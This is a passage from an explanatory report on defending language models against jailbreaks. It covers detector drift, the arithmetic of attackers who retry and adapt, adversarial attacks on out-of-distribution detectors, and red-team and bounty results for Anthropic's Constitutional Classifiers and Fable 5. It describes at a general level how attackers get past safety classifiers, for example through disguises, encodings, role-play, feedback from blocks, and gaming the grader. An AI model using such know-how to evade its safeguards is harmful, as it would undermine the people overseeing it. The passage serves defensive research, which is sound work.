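This decline is much smaller than in the malware studies, probably in part because of how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. To simulate daily traffic, the researchers sampled ten templates a day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and added a different harmful request to each. A template appears about 39 times on average, so many later attacks reuse wording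 from the first month. The miss rate on new templates could therefore be much higher than the 5.5% measured on the whole mixture. The harmless prompts also came from a different source, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the detector could have relied partly on differences in style.

Retraining every week nearly eliminated missed jailbreaks. Without retraining, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period. When retrained on human labels, it caught 99.7%. It also caught 99.7% when retrained on its own predictions, with no human labels after the first month. But when the human-labelled data covered only one week, self-training caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without retraining.

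Ten months may also be too short to reveal the risks of self-training. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that learns from its own labels, over two years. Its performance was stable for about 20 months, then deteriorated as it trained on its own incorrect labels.

Self-training didn't prepare the jailbreak detector for a sudden change of technique. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the main model, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

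A method called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does, was more successful. When the main model gives a harmful answer, a second model separates the suspected jailbreak wrapper from the request inside it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapper and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system flags the wrapper as a jailbreak. This caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, with a false positive rate of about 1% on the main dataset. Because the method starts only after a harmful answer, it is better suited to finding new attacks for the next round of training than to blocking them on first use.

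## Attackers who adapt to the detector

An adaptive attacker targets one detector and changes the attack in response to what it catches. The people who posted templates on JailbreakChat in 2023 weren't trying to get past the detector that Piet and colleagues later tested on those templates. A detector's average performance on unseen attacks overstates its protection against adaptive attackers, because they drop the attempts that fail and keep the ones that get through.

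Suppose a classifier catches 950 of 1,000 new attacks, and attackers share the 50 that work. If nine in ten attacks the next month are copies of those 50, and the classifier still catches 95% of the rest, its overall catch rate falls to 9.5% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

### Repeated attempts

If a classifier catches each attempt with probability c, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − cⁿ. At a catch rate of 95%, the chance of at least one miss is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. At 99.9%, an attacker needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance. A program could send that many quickly if nothing limited its rate.

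Real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares four attackers who all start with an average chance of 5% of getting through.

| Attacker | At least one miss in 14 attempts | In 45 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same prompt each time, and the classifier always gives the same verdict | 5% | 5% |
| Has an even chance of using an approach that never works, and otherwise a 10% chance on each attempt | 39% | 50% |
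| Makes independent attempts | 51% | 90% |
| Learns from failure, gaining one percentage point after each attempt | 82% | over 99.9% |

Dependence between attempts can therefore help either side. If the attempts all share one flaw, the attacker is much less likely to succeed than the formula implies. An attacker who builds each attempt on earlier ones is more likely to succeed, but this requires feedback, so an operator gains some protection by revealing little about why it blocked a request.

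Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make from each account. If the operator closes an account after three flags, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 14% chance per account, and making 14 attempts takes five accounts. The protection depends on how hard it is to open another account. Bans can also hit harmless users. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts has an 8% chance of getting at least three flags, assuming that false flags are independent. In practice, false flags would fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack, such as security researchers.

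A rate limit slows an attacker's search without changing the chance that any one attempt succeeds. At ten attempts a day, 45 attempts take five days, during which the operator may notice the flags and respond.

A single miss may also not be enough to cause harm. Anthropic's programmes concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the harmful questions in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues illustrate why with a project that needs many steps, assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten independent steps is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, but it rises to 52% with three independent tries at each step. Retries might help a novice less, because someone who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one doesn't know when to stop trying.

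### When the rejection score is the target

If a detector rejects a prompt for being far from harmless traffic, the attacker is likely to make the next version more like that traffic. The remaining attacks are then the ones most like harmless prompts, which the overlap limit makes hardest for any detector to catch. A distance detector's catch rate on encoded text and long templates, such as AdaptiveGuard's 95.5%, may therefore fall once attackers know about the detector.

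Disguises can make an attack less useful, however. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked directly, but only 32.3% with one disguise that attackers had used and 49% with another. An attacker may therefore get past a classifier but receive a poor answer. Because the two disguises reduced accuracy by different amounts, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find others that reduce it less.

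With a two-class safety classifier, an attacker can use the same change to get past both the label and the rejection rule. If the attacker rewrites the biscuit email until its harm score falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the classifier's confidence in the harmless label rises from 0.70 to 0.95, and a rule that rejects anything below 0.80 confidence no longer rejects the email.

Research on images shows that such thresholds can be fragile. A simple energy score might add up the colour values in a picture, each scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 of these values. Changing each one by 1/255 is practically invisible, but if every change lowers the energy, the total falls by 3,072 × 0.1/255, or about 1.2. An unfamiliar picture with an energy of −4.0 would then score −5.2, and a detector that rejects only pictures above −5.0 would accept it. Real scores are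 more complicated, but many behave roughly like this sum when the changes are this small.

The 2024 survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* defines a robust detector as one whose verdict stays the same under every change to the input up to some size ε. The detector must still accept a familiar picture, and still reject an unfamiliar one, after any such change, so an attacker needs to find only one that reverses the verdict.

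Attackers can easily fool detectors that have had no adversarial training. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, showed that a small, targeted change to an image could easily make a familiar image look unfamiliar or the reverse. This worked against softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, on both hard and easy pairs of image datasets. Combining several detectors made the attack less effective, as did using a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) notes that several kinds of detectors reach an AUROC above 0.99 when separating CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers, but are not robust without adversarial training.

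In adversarial training, the developer searches for the most damaging small change to each training picture and trains the network to handle the altered version correctly. Early results overstated how well this worked. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), previous defences had used very small changes, such as 1/255, or had left the familiar images unaltered to protect ordinary accuracy. Larger changes are still invisible to people, and an attacker can alter familiar or unfamiliar images. The paper's method applies adversarial training to the familiar images and a small set of example outliers, and adds a network that learns to recognise generated outliers.

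Operators also can't rely on a rejection rule to catch inputs that fool the classifier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) took familiar pictures, altered them by up to 1/255 to make an image classifier mislabel them, and gave them to several detectors, both ordinary and robust. The detectors flagged few of them as unfamiliar. The paper treats this as correct, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a familiar kind of picture, but a rule that rejects unfamiliar inputs would miss most of these classifier errors.

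Defenders can also make use of how scores react to small changes. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that familiar inputs tend to keep their scores under small changes better than unfamiliar ones. Its method searches for the small change that makes an input look least familiar, and uses the resulting score. Suppose higher scores mean more familiar. If a familiar picture falls from 10 to 9.5 and an unfamiliar one from 9 to 6, the gap between them grows from 1 to 3.5, which makes a threshold easier to set. The paper recommends combining this method with a network that has already had adversarial training.

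These image results apply only partly to prompts. Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255, and changing a single word may change the meaning. But an attacker can also rewrite a prompt completely, as long as the model still understands the request, and adversarial training against small changes doesn't guarantee protection against such rewrites. The image work shows that a high AUROC on fixed inputs is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, but it doesn't provide a figure that an operator of a text classifier could use.

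### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

The largest body of published evidence on adaptive attackers and safety classifiers comes from red-teaming, in which a developer invites people to attack its system. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution listing permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples to make them more varied.

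For the first programme, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000, knew how the system worked, and learned which of their answers had counted. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. No participant answered more than six questions with detail similar to that model's, even with all of that person's reports combined.

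The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, though, so no company could have used it as a regular filter. A classifier that blocks so much harmless content will also block many attacks by accident. Many of the high-scoring reports exploited the automated grading instead of getting past the classifiers, for instance with very long answers that earned points for length. The true leakage was therefore lower than the scores suggest. Some participants may also have put their effort into the grader, which would make the test of the classifiers less thorough than the hours imply.

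A later version was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated set of jailbreaks, 4.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers.

Anthropic then opened a public demonstration in February 2025, again guarding against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. In the automated test, a system of this kind had blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of attacks, yet people found a universal jailbreak within a week.

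Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier to break than a live product. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. Both points are fair, but a real attacker may have more than a week and doesn't have to report a success.

### The successor system

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar programmes on four later systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight. Compute in the table is relative to the first system listed.

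| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None in the programme | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5% |

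Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and took 30 hours to find its one vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest robustness of the four, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to establish that. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the cascade, 5 in 569,000 attempts, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The fall in cost is much better established than any gain in robustness from the cascade to the final system.

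The cascade's result also depended on who was attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a group of testers finds no universal jailbreak in a given number of hours, that result therefore applies only to those testers and their tools.

The programmes also differed, which makes the rows hard to compare. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with marking guides. These changes probably made the later tests harder on the classifiers, which would strengthen the case for the newer systems.

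Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%. The 87% figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the earlier sample of 5,000 conversations. The table above instead uses Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system, and there the rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

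### Results for 2026 models

Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the same two-stage design. Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold up against top experts for several days, not indefinitely, according to its system card. The card reports several tests from before and around the June 2026 launch.

| Test | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
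| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Outside partner, 30 published jailbreaks | Fable 5 | Single requests | Complied with none |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then partial progress on longer tasks |

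The last two rows clearly show the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. None of 30 published jailbreaks worked on single harmful requests, while specialists who adapted their approach got answers to single questions within hours. The institute could not reliably complete long tasks in the time it had, and it was still testing when the model came out. It warned that the time its team took does not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

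Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the bounties. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The automated red-teamer could go back after a block. It completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with those models' ordinary safeguards. The fall to 5% is therefore good evidence that the new classifiers made a large difference against this attacker, though a more capable one could do better.

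*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that both models resisted most automated attacks, and that most of the successes came from adaptive ones. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to the system card, the company Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply that attack to safeguards like Fable 5's. It had limited success but found no universal jailbreak.

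People also disagree about what counts as a break. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, days after the launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

Anthropic reported in its system card for Fable 5.1, which was released in September, that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This does not mean it found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's draft severity scale adds up four scores: how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. A universal jailbreak that is hard to use and known only to a trusted tester would lose points on the last two, so it might not be rated critical unless Anthropic used its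 discretion to raise the rating.

Results for other companies are sparser. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, says the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker attributes such gains to targeted investment, including separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. The gains also differ between harm topics, so a model whose biology safeguards take a long time to break may not be as well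 protected on other topics.

The time a tester takes to first get past the detector is a more suitable measure than the catch rate, because it reflects the effort an attack takes. But that time depends on the tester's skill, tools and experience with similar systems, and later attackers can reuse a published attack in minutes.

### Adding layers

Developers reply that no classifier has to withstand attackers alone. If two layers each miss 5% of attempts and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.25% of attempts get past both, and an attacker needs 277 attempts instead of 14 for an even chance of getting one through. If the second layer misses 40% of what gets past the first, the combined miss rate is 2% and 35 attempts are enough. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the layers making different mistakes.

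Cunningham and colleagues compared an activation probe with a fine-tuned classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attacks they had never used in training. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less closely correlated than those of two fine-tuned classifiers, and averaging the two scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone. This is evidence that the probe adds something. But people wrote those attacks against earlier systems, so the test shows how the two layers' mistakes are related on fixed attacks, not how easily an adaptive attacker could find inputs that both layers miss.

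Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers, but its summary includes no measurements of this. The only adaptive test of the combined system is the programme that found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

Other kinds of safeguards are less likely to share a classifier's mistakes. Besides classifiers, Anthropic lists access controls, training the main model to refuse, and offline monitoring, which examines traffic afterwards. Offline monitoring can detect attackers from their failed attempts, since someone who needs 45 attempts to get past a classifier that catches 95% of attacks will usually have set off dozens of flags first. It helps much less against someone who copies a working attack and succeeds on the first try.

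Mistakes outside the classifiers can also make them ineffective. In the first programme, Sharma and colleagues traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one report to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

### Retraining from a few examples

Another approach is to accept that some new attacks will succeed and fix them quickly, which *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed as an alternative to seeking perfect robustness. Once a new jailbreak is known, a language model writes many variations on it (called "proliferation"), and the developer retrains the guardrail on them. In the paper's benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of both the observed kinds of jailbreak and others outside those kinds, and only modestly increased refusals of harmless queries. The variations were important for catching attempts unlike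 the original examples.

Later results support only the narrower part of this claim, that a developer can quickly fix a known weakness. AdaptiveGuard typically learned to detect a disguise after a couple of updates, and Anthropic announced a classifier retrained to detect the Amazon researchers' technique less than three weeks after their report led to export controls on the model.

A developer can respond only after someone notices the attack, and the attack keeps working until the new classifier is ready. If an account can send ten requests a day and the response takes two weeks, each attacker who has the technique can use it 140 times. Anthropic had suspended all access to Fable 5 because of the export controls, so ordinary users were not using an unpatched model during the delay. Anthropic has since announced a bounty programme for reporting jailbreaks and a team to watch the main reporting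 channels around the clock, which should shorten the delay for attacks that honest people find.

Repeated fixes may also make a classifier increasingly strict, as the fix for the Amazon technique did. Developers can later reverse some of that strictness, as the August update to the biology classifier did, but that update took several weeks of rewriting the constitution and retraining.

### Whether new attacks reuse old elements

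Retraining would help most if new attacks were largely combinations of a limited set of old techniques, such as role-play, translation and encoding. Twenty techniques can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A developer couldn't collect examples of every combination, but might not need to if the classifier learned to recognize the individual techniques.

Sharma and colleagues built their automated test by combining elements from published jailbreaks, their own red-teaming and text transformations. To test generalisation, they set aside 5,681 attempts that used elements absent from the disguises in the training data. The guarded system stopped more than 95% of these, compared with 14% for the model alone. Training on more transformations generally improved the catch rate.

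These results involve more than new combinations of known elements, because some of the elements were new to the training data. But Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, which may have raised the score. The output classifier may also have caught some of these attacks from the answers alone. To test the recombination view directly, a researcher could train one classifier on every element but withhold some combinations, train another without some of the elements, and compare how often each misses attacks.

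The public demonstration suggests that attackers reuse old elements, but not that this makes them easy to stop. Anthropic lists encodings, role-play and prompt injection among the most successful strategies, all well known at the time. The company had also trained its classifiers on examples disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. Participants still found combinations that the classifiers missed, because they could try many and keep the few that worked. An attack made from familiar parts may be easier to fix once it is reported, because the developer already knows how to generate more examples of each part.
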